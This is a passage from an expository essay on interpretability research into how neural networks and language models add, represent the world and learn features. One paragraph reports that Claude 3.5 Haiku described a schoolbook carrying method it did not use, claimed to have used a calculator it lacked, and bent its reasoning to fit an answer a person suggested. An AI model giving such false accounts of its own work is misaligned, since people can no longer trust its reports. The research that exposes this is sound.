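Networks may also combine the frequencies differently. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues named the procedure above the "clock" and reported that some networks use another one, the "pizza". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a clock network adds the two numbers' *angles*, which requires multiplying their coordinates, whereas a pizza network adds the coordinates.

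Adding the coordinates of two points on a circle gives a point in the direction midway between them, or exactly opposite. For 3 and 5, that is the direction of 4. Later layers then have to double the angle, which gives 8, or 1 when p is 7, and removes the ambiguity between a direction and its opposite. Unlike in a clock network, the new point's distance from the center depends on how far apart the two numbers are. With p = 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1, but their points lie at distances of 2, 1.25 and 0.45. A pizza network therefore gets a weak signal at a given frequency when its two numbers are nearly opposite each other on that frequency's circle, and must rely on other frequencies.

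*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 35 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7, it must be 23. The networks do something similar but approximate. In the table above, k = 1 favours the answers 0, 1 and 2, while k = 2 favours 1, 4 and 5, and only 1 is in both groups. Clock and pizza networks both narrow down the answer this way, though their neurons combine the inputs differently.

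Whether this makes them one algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm has to specify. The answer matters little for Davies's criterion, because each design uses the same components for every pair. The difference between the designs matters more for predicting mistakes, since only a pizza network should have particular trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

A tacit rule should also be available when the numbers arrive in an unfamiliar form. *Assign and Add* (2026) tested this with a small model that received numbers either directly or as the values of variables. The researchers paired problems from the two forms that had the same underlying sum, and the model's activations just before the last feed-forward layer were very similar within each pair. They were much less similar when the researchers shuffled the pairs. For problems with variables, the model first looked up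 the values and then used the same periodic mechanism that it used for numbers given directly.

### Addition in language models

These small networks did only modular arithmetic. A large language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with between about 6 and 70 billion weights, including GPT-J and two of Meta's Llama models. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" in all four basic operations. To find which components mattered, they replaced each component's activation in turn with its activation for a different problem and measured how far the answer shifted. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, a small number of attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) copied the numbers and the operator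 to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. The components they selected accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of these feed-forward layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce the answer.

Most of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even. An automatic test of how well a neuron's activity matched a pattern found that 91% of the most important neurons implemented at least one of these heuristics. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raised the score of 158 a little, and only their combined effect made it the highest-scoring answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and conclude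 that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table.

Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic reduced the model's accuracy more on problems the heuristic covered than on others. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still solved most of them, which shows how much the heuristics overlap. A lack of relevant heuristics didn't explain the model's mistakes, since the problems it got wrong had more of them on average, but with a slightly weaker combined push towards the correct answer.

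The researchers also looked for a shift like grokking in saved versions of the Pythia model from different stages of its training, but found none. The heuristics built up gradually from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, and no other mechanism appeared beneath them. The researchers' main reservation is that they devised the categories themselves, by looking at patterns that people find easy to recognise. A different set of categories might have shown more unity.

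Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three similar models and found something much closer to Nanda's clock. They tested the models on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 3.1 98%. In all three, the activations for a number had a component that grew steadily with its size, plus positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period is how far you count before you return to the starting point, so a number's position on the period-10 circle depends on its last digit, and its position on the period-2 circle depends on whether it is odd or even. A line that climbs as it goes round a circle is a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

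"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J adds numbers by representing them as a helix. The model was given a sum with the wrong first number, and then the activation for the right number was inserted. This raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. Inserting a helix approximation of that activation raised it by 7.21, while an approximation with the same number of terms but no circles raised it by 3.09. Attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

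Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the crucial step, the multiplication of sines and cosines that would combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, though they suspect it happens. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1, which was by far the best of the three models at addition. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic statistical summary of the activations, so the models probably encode more about numbers than the helix captures.

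### Twenty-eight neurons

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) filled part of this gap by studying how the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle with twelve positions, where it could have found the answer by moving six places round.

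The evidence comes from transferring activations between problems. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the model's activations carrying the result of "six months after August" and inserted it while the model processed an ordinary sum. The model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. Across many such transfers, it gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, over 60% of the time. The intermediate sum was often present even when the model failed to name the right month. For those problems, transferring the activations recovered the correct sum (for example, 30 for "twenty months after October") in 63% of cases.

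They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the rest of the neurons in the layer's feed-forward part to zero cut it only to 86%, mostly through errors on pairs of large numbers. Calculations with months, weekdays and hours each relied on some of the same neurons. The neurons fall into groups, each with its own period. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 jointly produce an arrow that points to 2 on their circle, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The groups with other periods do the same on their own circles. Two neurons track only whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to the numbers just above and below the right answer.

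A neuron that responds to odd sums looks like a heuristic on its own, and like part of a circle when studied with its group. This makes the dispute between heuristics and trigonometry look smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues already accepted that models use periodic features, but thought these were only part of the mechanism. The choice of problems may also explain some of the difference, since their study covered four operations, and nearly half of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that one.

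The heuristic and trigonometric accounts still differ on whether the model represents the sum itself. It doesn't need to if each heuristic independently adds support for an answer, but on the trigonometric account it constructs the sum first and then derives the answer from it. The transfers support the trigonometric account for Llama 3.1, because an activation from a question about months could make the model produce a number that neither prompt contained. But this evidence covers only one model and fairly small sums, and Feucht and colleagues haven't explained how the model converts 14 to February.

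These models give mixed results on Davies's criterion. If the component is the whole group of 28 neurons, it is used for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, a wider range than the rule for adding numbers requires. If it is a single neuron, it is used only for cases that fit a pattern, and the model needs many such neurons to get one sum right. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that the name "addition circuit" suggests one self-contained mechanism, whereas researchers have found "an interacting plurality". A plurality can still meet the criterion if the same plurality operates in every case. The five frequencies in Nanda's network come close to this, but the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found do not, because a different selection of them is active for each problem.

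None of these studies shows a model adding column by column, which would have made Warren's reply to Kripke apply. These models treat a number of up to three digits as a single token and add such numbers in one step. A longer number takes up several tokens, so the model needs a further procedure to combine the results. Researchers have found a mechanism that adds over a limited range, and more time would not extend it to numbers of any length.

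### How the model describes its own addition

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using features that are easier to interpret, then graphed how these features influenced one another. The graph showed two parallel pathways. One estimated the size of the sum. The other used a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The same feature was also active in text with no explicit sum, such as when the model had to predict the year of a journal issue from its volume number, so it applied to many cases, but only those with the right last digits.

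When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it gave the method schools teach: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying. Claude could state a rule for addition, but that rule didn't produce its answer. This is a real example of the problem with applying Quine's test to chatbots.

The same methods showed that a written explanation can also be accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched the graph, which showed it working out the square root of 64. But another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. When the prompt included a person's answer to that problem, Claude worked backwards from it and chose an intermediate value that would lead there. When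 the suggested answer was changed, Claude's reasoning changed to fit the new one.

Working that a model writes out before its answer can help cause that answer, unlike an explanation it gives afterwards. If a model does addition by writing down each column and each carried digit, those digits become part of its input and can influence what it writes next. The model might therefore follow the schoolbook rule in its written working while using quite different mechanisms to compute each small sum.

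Anthropic's graphs have serious gaps. They don't explain why attention heads attend to one token rather than another, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might perform computations their method misses. The graphs also describe an imitation of the model, which may produce the same outputs through different computations.

### Taking the weights apart

Most of the studies above look mainly at activations. A newer approach studies the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that if gradient descent writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Early versions of this approach split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, while requiring only a few components to be active for each input.

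Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a complete but tiny language model, with 67 million weights and four layers. They approximated each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the incoming activations and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. They also trained a second network to estimate which pieces the model needs for each token. Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should then leave the output unchanged.

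The requirement about combinations guards against mistakes when two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so a simple test would classify both as unused, but removing either one alone would change the output. Trying every combination is impossible, so the method searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

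Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's weights into pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use. An average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many pieces had a recognisable function, often involving several attention heads. Two of them together detect "it" followed by certain forms of verbs such as "be", which helps the model distinguish different kinds of sentence. They also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

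This helps with the difficulty in Schröder's proposal that rules and memorised exceptions share the same weights. If the weights divide into parts that are each used only for a particular class of inputs, a researcher can examine which parts a set of cases has in common.

The decomposition is still approximate. When the researchers kept only the pieces that their method marked as needed, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A more intensive search for damaging combinations of pieces also made the outputs diverge from the original model's, by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 25 after 160, on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a correct decomposition wouldn't need to survive every possible attack, but the results show that pieces marked as unneeded can still have large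 effects in some combinations. Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extended weight decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. They point out that the same weights can be split in many ways. To narrow the choice, their method ties each piece to the features in the activations that it reads or writes. They used it to recover mechanisms behind the model's performance on a well-known test, in which it must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The range of possible splits complicates Davies's criterion, because many responses might share a component under one split but depend on several separate pieces under another. Interventions can rule out splits that misdescribe what the network does, but more than one may remain.

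## Does training produce representations?

Kantamneni and Tegmark could read the last digit of a number from its position on a circle in a language model's activations. Many machine learning researchers would call the circle a representation for that reason alone. Philosophers usually require more. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophical theories of representation have converged on two conditions. An internal state must reliably carry information about something, and the system must use that information to guide its later processing and behaviour.

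A system can easily carry information without using it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree does nothing with it. Similarly, *Use and usability* (2026) points out that information a researcher can decode from one brain area plays no role in producing the animal's behaviour if no other part of the system receives it. A neural network computes its activations from its input, so even one with random weights carries plenty of information about that input.

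Many philosophers also say that a state is a representation only if it can be wrong. A map can show a bridge that isn't there, but if a drought leaves a tree one ring short, only the person who counts the rings to find its age is mistaken. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding included this requirement in her 2023 criteria for representations in language models, because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representations can leave misrepresentation out. But without a standard of correctness, it is hard to say what a state represents.

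### How training could set the standard

Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when the frog sees a fly, and occasionally when it sees a bee. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution is to appeal to the state's function, which is what it is supposed to respond to. Nicholas Shea argued in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that functions come from whatever stabilised a behaviour in the past. Frogs snap at small black flying things because these have mostly been nutritious, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

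Training also stabilises some dispositions and removes others. Suppose a state in a language model usually occurs after plural subjects, but sometimes occurs after a singular subject followed by a plural noun, as in "The key to the cabinets". Gradient descent strengthened the weights that produce this state because the state helped to predict verbs, and verbs in the training text mostly agree with their subjects. The state's function is therefore to track the subject's number. When it occurs after "The key to the cabinets", it misrepresents the subject as plural rather than correctly representing "plural subject or plural noun nearby".

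Fred Dretske had proposed something similar in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his account, a state's content is what it carried information about during a learning period, and the state can be wrong only after that period. Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of a person's learning period. A network's training has a clear end, but Dretske's account still doesn't fit networks, because they also make errors throughout training. An account based on what training reinforced can allow for those errors.

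### One complete test

Millière and Buckner describe a series of steps for testing whether a language model represents grammatical number. They cite an experiment by Lasri and colleagues (2022) for the second step, and propose using the third and fourth to diagnose misrepresentation.

1. **Decode the number.** Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations at one layer whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They then try it on new sentences. If it succeeds there, it hasn't just memorised its training examples, and the layer does carry the information. The model might still ignore it.
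2. **Erase it.** The researchers remove the information about number from the activations and leave the rest intact. Lasri and colleagues found that this impaired agreement. The information was therefore not idle. If the erasure had damaged other abilities as much, the cause might simply have been general disruption.
3. **Examine an error.** Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe reads "singular", the model had the right number and something went wrong later. If it reads "plural", the mistake was already present at that layer, though it might not have caused the wrong verb.
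4. **Correct the value.** The researchers shift the activations to a value that the probe reads as "singular". If the model now prefers "is", the wrong value probably caused the error.

These four steps don't establish what the state represents. A state that meant "the next verb will be plural" would also pass them, since verbs normally agree with their subjects in number. Researchers could look for other effects of the state. If changing it also made the model refer to the key as "they" in the next sentence, that would support the view that the state represents the subject's number.

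A probe is an especially weak test when several things are decodable at once. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that probes can't show which of them the model uses. To find that out, researchers have to intervene.

### Facts about the world or facts about text

Grammatical number is a property of language, and it is harder to show that a model trained only on text represents something outside language, such as the city of Warsaw and not just the word "Warsaw". One approach relies on structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. In some models of route planning, rats use these links between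 cells to find the shortest way to a goal.

Researchers have found many such correspondences in language models. The activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and the activations for historical events have a direction that follows their dates. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against concluding too much from this, because with enough freedom in matching one set of things to another, almost any structure corresponds to almost any other. For example, slight differences in hue among a brain's neurons might happen to match a pattern in the person's surroundings, even though nothing in the brain responds to the neurons' hue.

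On Williams's account, a correspondence gives a state its content only if the system exploits that correspondence. This means later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the outside structure.

An experiment that Williams discusses provides some evidence of sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that language models get from a country's name to its capital's name partly by adding a particular list of numbers to the activations. Adding the list that changed "Poland" to "Warsaw" while the model was processing "China" tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is evidently more complicated than this.

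It is less clear whether success depends on a match with the world, because that depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but few people have heard about it. "Warsaw" is now wrong if a model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the next token, because most people would still write it.

Williams thinks a model's training history determines its task. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to the next token, whether the resulting sentence is true or false. Patrick Butlin made a similar argument in 2021, that next-token prediction is the wrong sort of objective to give internal states the function of tracking the world. Williams, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière, say training on human ratings is different because raters reject some answers *for* being false. Ratings still track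 the facts imperfectly, since raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw". Rewards track the facts more closely when they come from a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs.

Williams accepts that a model with only pretraining could also represent the world, to help it predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might first work out a country's real capital and then avoid it. But it could equally rely on which words tend to occur together. Colour words are related in text in ways that resemble how the colours themselves are related, so a model that used only the text would also appear to have a map of the colours.

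To distinguish the two possibilities, Williams proposes changing the model's activations so that they match either the facts or the word statistics more closely. The facts and the statistics sometimes differ, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. The change that improves performance more would show which correspondence the model uses.

Chen and colleagues had done part of this in 2023. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the values that fitted the cities' true locations, and the models became much worse at naming each city's country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly. Williams notes that the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had only been trained to predict text, and that they didn't test whether the activations corresponded to word statistics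 instead. The experiment therefore shows that the models use something aligned with geography, but what they use could still be a pattern in how people write about places.

### Othello boards

Board games avoid some of these difficulties because researchers know the complete state of the board that the text describes. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves from Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the contents of each square from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations so that a square appeared to hold a disc of the other colour, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

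This is strong evidence that the network has the information and uses it, and Millière and Buckner treat the network as a good example of a world model in a minimal sense. But the probes gave different results when classifying pieces as black or white than when classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's.

In 2024, another group examined how such a network works out what is on each square. They concluded that it uses a bag of heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic. The heuristics sometimes conflict, but together they usually give the right answer. The earlier result still stands, because the network can represent each square and use those representations even if it has no single procedure for updating the whole board. Someone who says the network has a world model may mean either that it has these representations or that it has such a procedure.

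Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello could use the board for a new task. They trained networks of five different designs to predict moves, until about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal. They then fine-tuned the networks on 100 small datasets, each of which assigned a random label of 0 or 1 to every board position in it. Different orders of play can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give those orders the same label. It should also often give different labels to different boards.

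The scores below are for the transformer. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The untrained network started with random weights and was then trained on the labels.

| | Untrained | Trained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for the same board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different labels for different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |

Training on Othello apparently didn't make the transformer any better at treating the same board alike. The other four designs improved on that measure, but all five got worse at telling different boards apart. The second score is hard to interpret alone, since a network that answers erratically will also tend to label different boards differently. Vafa and colleagues therefore checked which boards the trained networks confused, and found that the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. When the team fine-tuned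 a network to write out the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

This is roughly what we would expect if training history determines a state's function. Training rewarded only correct predictions of the next move, so the network didn't need to represent a square correctly while that square had no effect on the next move. If the square matters several moves later, the network can work it out again then from the list of moves.

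Vafa and colleagues' test shows what a network can draw on when it learns a new task from 100 examples, whereas the interventions show what it uses to choose a move. A network might use its board representation to play and still learn some easier pattern when fine-tuned.

### Planetary orbits

In a more famous experiment from the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems of up to ten planets each, about 20 billion tokens in all. It learned to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions.

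Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating each one as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². To test whether the transformer had learned this force law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

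The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer on thousands of solar systems and used a formula-searching program to find a law that fitted its answers. They did this for five samples and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When another predictor was given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law from its answers every time. The data were therefore sufficient to find the law, and the transformer behaved as though gravity differed from sample to sample.

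Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the transformer therefore represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of a coordinate from the transformer's embeddings accounted for only 86% of its variance. A model that represents the planets' positions only roughly can't work out the distances on which the force depends.

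Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, in a simpler setting with one planet per system. They added noise to the earlier positions so that the models would learn to recover from small errors. What the models learned depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

| Earlier positions available | Variance decoded for the shape of the ellipse | Variance decoded for the force |
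|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 99.8% | About 90% |
| 2 | About 90% | About 99.9% |

The transformer could fit an ellipse to a long history of positions and continue along it, as Kepler did. When it had only two positions, fitting an ellipse was harder and the force became more useful. Liu and colleagues regard only the use of force as real physical understanding. But the models with long histories did better at the prediction task they were trained on, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

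If Vafa's transformer had also learned about ellipses, it would still have failed Vafa and colleagues' test, because they tested only for Newton's quantities. In that case, it would have represented something about orbits, but the wrong thing for computing forces. Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own models, so they haven't established that Vafa's transformer learned them. They also used only linear probes. Their results satisfy the information condition, but no one has shown that changing the decoded ellipse or force would change the predicted orbit accordingly.

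### Behaviour and reports

The use condition does not specify what a system uses a representation *for*. One notion of usability in *Use and usability* is availability, which is how far activity in one part of a system can influence activity in others. A state might be available for choosing a move in Othello but not for labelling boards.

The same question arises when a language model describes itself. Kim and Lee found a vowel-sound direction that the model could use to choose an article but could hardly use to answer questions about the sound. Researchers can test other states by changing them and comparing the effects on the model's behaviour and on its report. If only the behaviour changes, the model uses the state but can't report it. If only the report changes, the state helps produce the description of the behaviour but not the behaviour itself. A model's inability to report something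 is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can behave perfectly and still have bad representations. They studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, which makes it easy to see what the neuron contributes.

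Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an algorithm bred new ones by mutating and combining the underlying networks. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a network with the same layout random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

The networks are very different inside. The Picbreeder network has left–right symmetry in its early layers and separate neurons for features such as the mouth and eyes. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons form a patchwork that isn't symmetrical until the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the skull.

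Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representations fractured, because the network handles the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. Evans draws a similar contrast between one state that explains many sentences and a separate state for each. The network conforms to the skull's symmetry without representing it. It can still represent smaller things, since fractured representations can carry information and be used by the network.

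Looking at single neurons could miss order that is spread across them, so Kumar and colleagues also examined combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked fractured, and the Picbreeder network still varied in sensible ways.

The comparison may also be unfair to gradient descent. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that Picbreeder favours networks whose mutations produce varied pictures that people find interesting. Gradient descent only had to match one picture. The tidy response to changed weights therefore comes partly from the selection by Picbreeder's visitors. When *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the visitors with AI models that can judge images, the resulting skull network was much less fractured than the trained one, but its weights didn't neatly control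 features such as the mouth or eyes.

It is also uncertain how closely the skull network resembles a language model. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that it used different mechanisms for different objects, but it might have used one mechanism that the animal words disturbed. They acknowledge that such errors become rare in larger models, but argue that the fracture could remain even when behaviour no longer reveals it. Whether it does has to be checked case by case. In Llama 3.1, the same 28 neurons contribute to sums of plain numbers, months and hours, which is the kind of reuse that fracture would prevent.

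Later work suggests that gradient descent can do better under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest. This reduced one picture network from 5,477 weights to 343, and its neurons became more symmetrical. To score the networks, they changed one weight at a time and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks cut to the same size by three other methods scored 0, so the choice of connections to keep mattered more than their number. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

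In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), who include two of the researchers behind the original skull study, changed the training itself. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty encourages the network to form them. It made the picture networks' neurons visibly more orderly.

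They also tried it on division modulo 97, which is related to the addition task that Nanda and colleagues studied. Combined with weight decay, the method reduced the median number of training steps a transformer needed for grokking by a factor of about 12. An easily compressed network could still handle two similar cases separately, so compressibility doesn't guarantee a unified representation. But the experiment gives some support to the claim that how a network represents its task affects how soon it generalises, even when its answers to the training problems are already correct.

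## Does training build new features or reweight existing ones?

In a network with random weights, each unit's activation already varies with some property of the input, called a feature, even if it is only an arbitrary mixture of pixels or tokens. Training might leave these features almost unchanged and adjust how much each one counts towards the output. Or it might change the features themselves, which is what researchers usually mean when they say that a network learns representations.

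### Lazy training

Let w be the list of a network's weights, w₀ their values before training, and f(x; w) the output for an input x. If training moves the weights only a little, then

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(x; w₀) is the gradient of the output, which lists how fast the output for x would change if each weight rose slightly. The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. The gradient on the right-hand side keeps its starting value, so it acts as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how much each one contributes. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training "lazy" if the network and this linear approximation stay close until training stops. If they don't, the features change during training, and researchers call this feature learning.

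A network with only two weights, u and v, can either build new features or reweight existing ones. Its output is u·v minus the starting value of u·v, so it starts at 0, and training has to raise it to 1. If u and v start out equal, gradient descent changes them equally, and training is finished when u² has risen by 1.

| | Both weights start at 10 | Both weights start at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of each weight | 10.05 | 1.005 |
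| Change in each weight | 0.5% | About tenfold |
| Final output | 1 | 1 |
| Output by the linear approximation | 0.998 | 0.181 |

The output changes with u at the rate v, and with v at the rate u. When both start at 10, these rates are high, so the weights barely have to move and the rates hardly change. When both start at 0.1, the weights have to grow a lot, and the rates grow with them. The linear approximation leaves out this growth and accounts for less than a fifth of the final output.

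Chizat and colleagues give a number for predicting lazy training from the starting weights. For squared error, it is the distance between the starting output and the target, times how fast the gradient changes as the weights change, divided by the squared length of the gradient. A value far below 1 guarantees lazy training. For the two-weight network, the value is 0.005 when the weights start at 10 and 50 when they start at 0.1.

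### Similarity to training examples

A network that trains lazily responds to a new input according to its similarity to the training examples. Each training step moves the weights by some multiple of each example's gradient, so the total movement, w − w₀, is a weighted sum of those gradients. Putting this sum into the approximation gives

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(xᵢ; w₀)

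The coefficient cᵢ reflects the network's errors on example xᵢ during training. K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It is large for two inputs when changing the same weights would affect both outputs in the same way. Ren's formula for a single training step contains the same measure of similarity. Suppose the network trains on one example, and its output for that example rises by 1. If the kernel value between a new input and the example is half the example's kernel value with itself, the output for the new input rises by 0.5.

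A system that predicts by adding up similarities to stored examples is called a kernel machine. It resembles the analogical model of word formation that Hofmann and colleagues compared with GPT-J. In lazy training, the architecture and random starting weights determine which inputs count as similar before the network sees any data.

Jacot and colleagues showed that the tangent kernel normally changes during training but stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Chizat and colleagues attributed lazy training to the scale of the network's output rather than to the network's width. If the output starts near zero and you multiply it by a large enough factor, almost any model trains lazily, because small changes in the weights are enough to reach the target.

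Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training works well. They generated data with a network of three neurons and trained a second network to imitate it. When the second network started with small weights, its neurons moved until they matched the original three. When it started with large weights, its neurons barely moved, yet it fitted the training data about equally well. In a version with 100 input dimensions, the networks with larger starting weights did worse on new data. Standard image-recognition networks also got worse as the researchers made their training lazier, eventually doing no better than some classical linear methods. The researchers conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning.

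The network that learned modular addition by rotation is a clear case of feature learning. Its embeddings started out random, and training arranged them on circles.

### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that lazy training is not required. At any point in training, a small step changes the output for x by a sum over the training examples. Each term in the sum is the error signal on one example multiplied by the tangent kernel at the current weights. Adding up all the steps gives

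f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

In this formula, b is the output of the untrained network. K is now the "path kernel", which adds up the tangent kernel over the path the weights took during training. The coefficient aᵢ is an average of the error signal on example xᵢ. For any architecture, the formula is exact for infinitely small training steps and approximate for small ones.

Domingos concluded that a deep network memorises its training data and compares new inputs with it, and that its weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples". He therefore doubted that deep learning discovers new representations. In his view, the architecture supplies the features in advance, and gradient descent only selects among them.

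The main objection is that the path kernel depends on what happened during training. People choose the kernel for most kernel machines beforehand, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains, but the path kernel doesn't exist until training is over. For the two-weight network, the tangent kernel is u² + v². When the weights start at 10, it is practically fixed, rising only from 200 to 202. When they start at 0.1, it rises about a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.02. Domingos's formula covers both cases, so it doesn't establish whether the features changed. A language model that had learned to represent grammatical number could treat two sentences as similar because both had plural subjects, and its path kernel would include that similarity.

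Domingos also acknowledges that the coefficients in his formula vary with the new input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine gives each stored example one fixed coefficient. He can make them all equal by moving the error signals into the kernel, but then K depends both on how similar the two inputs are and on how wrong the network was about the stored example.

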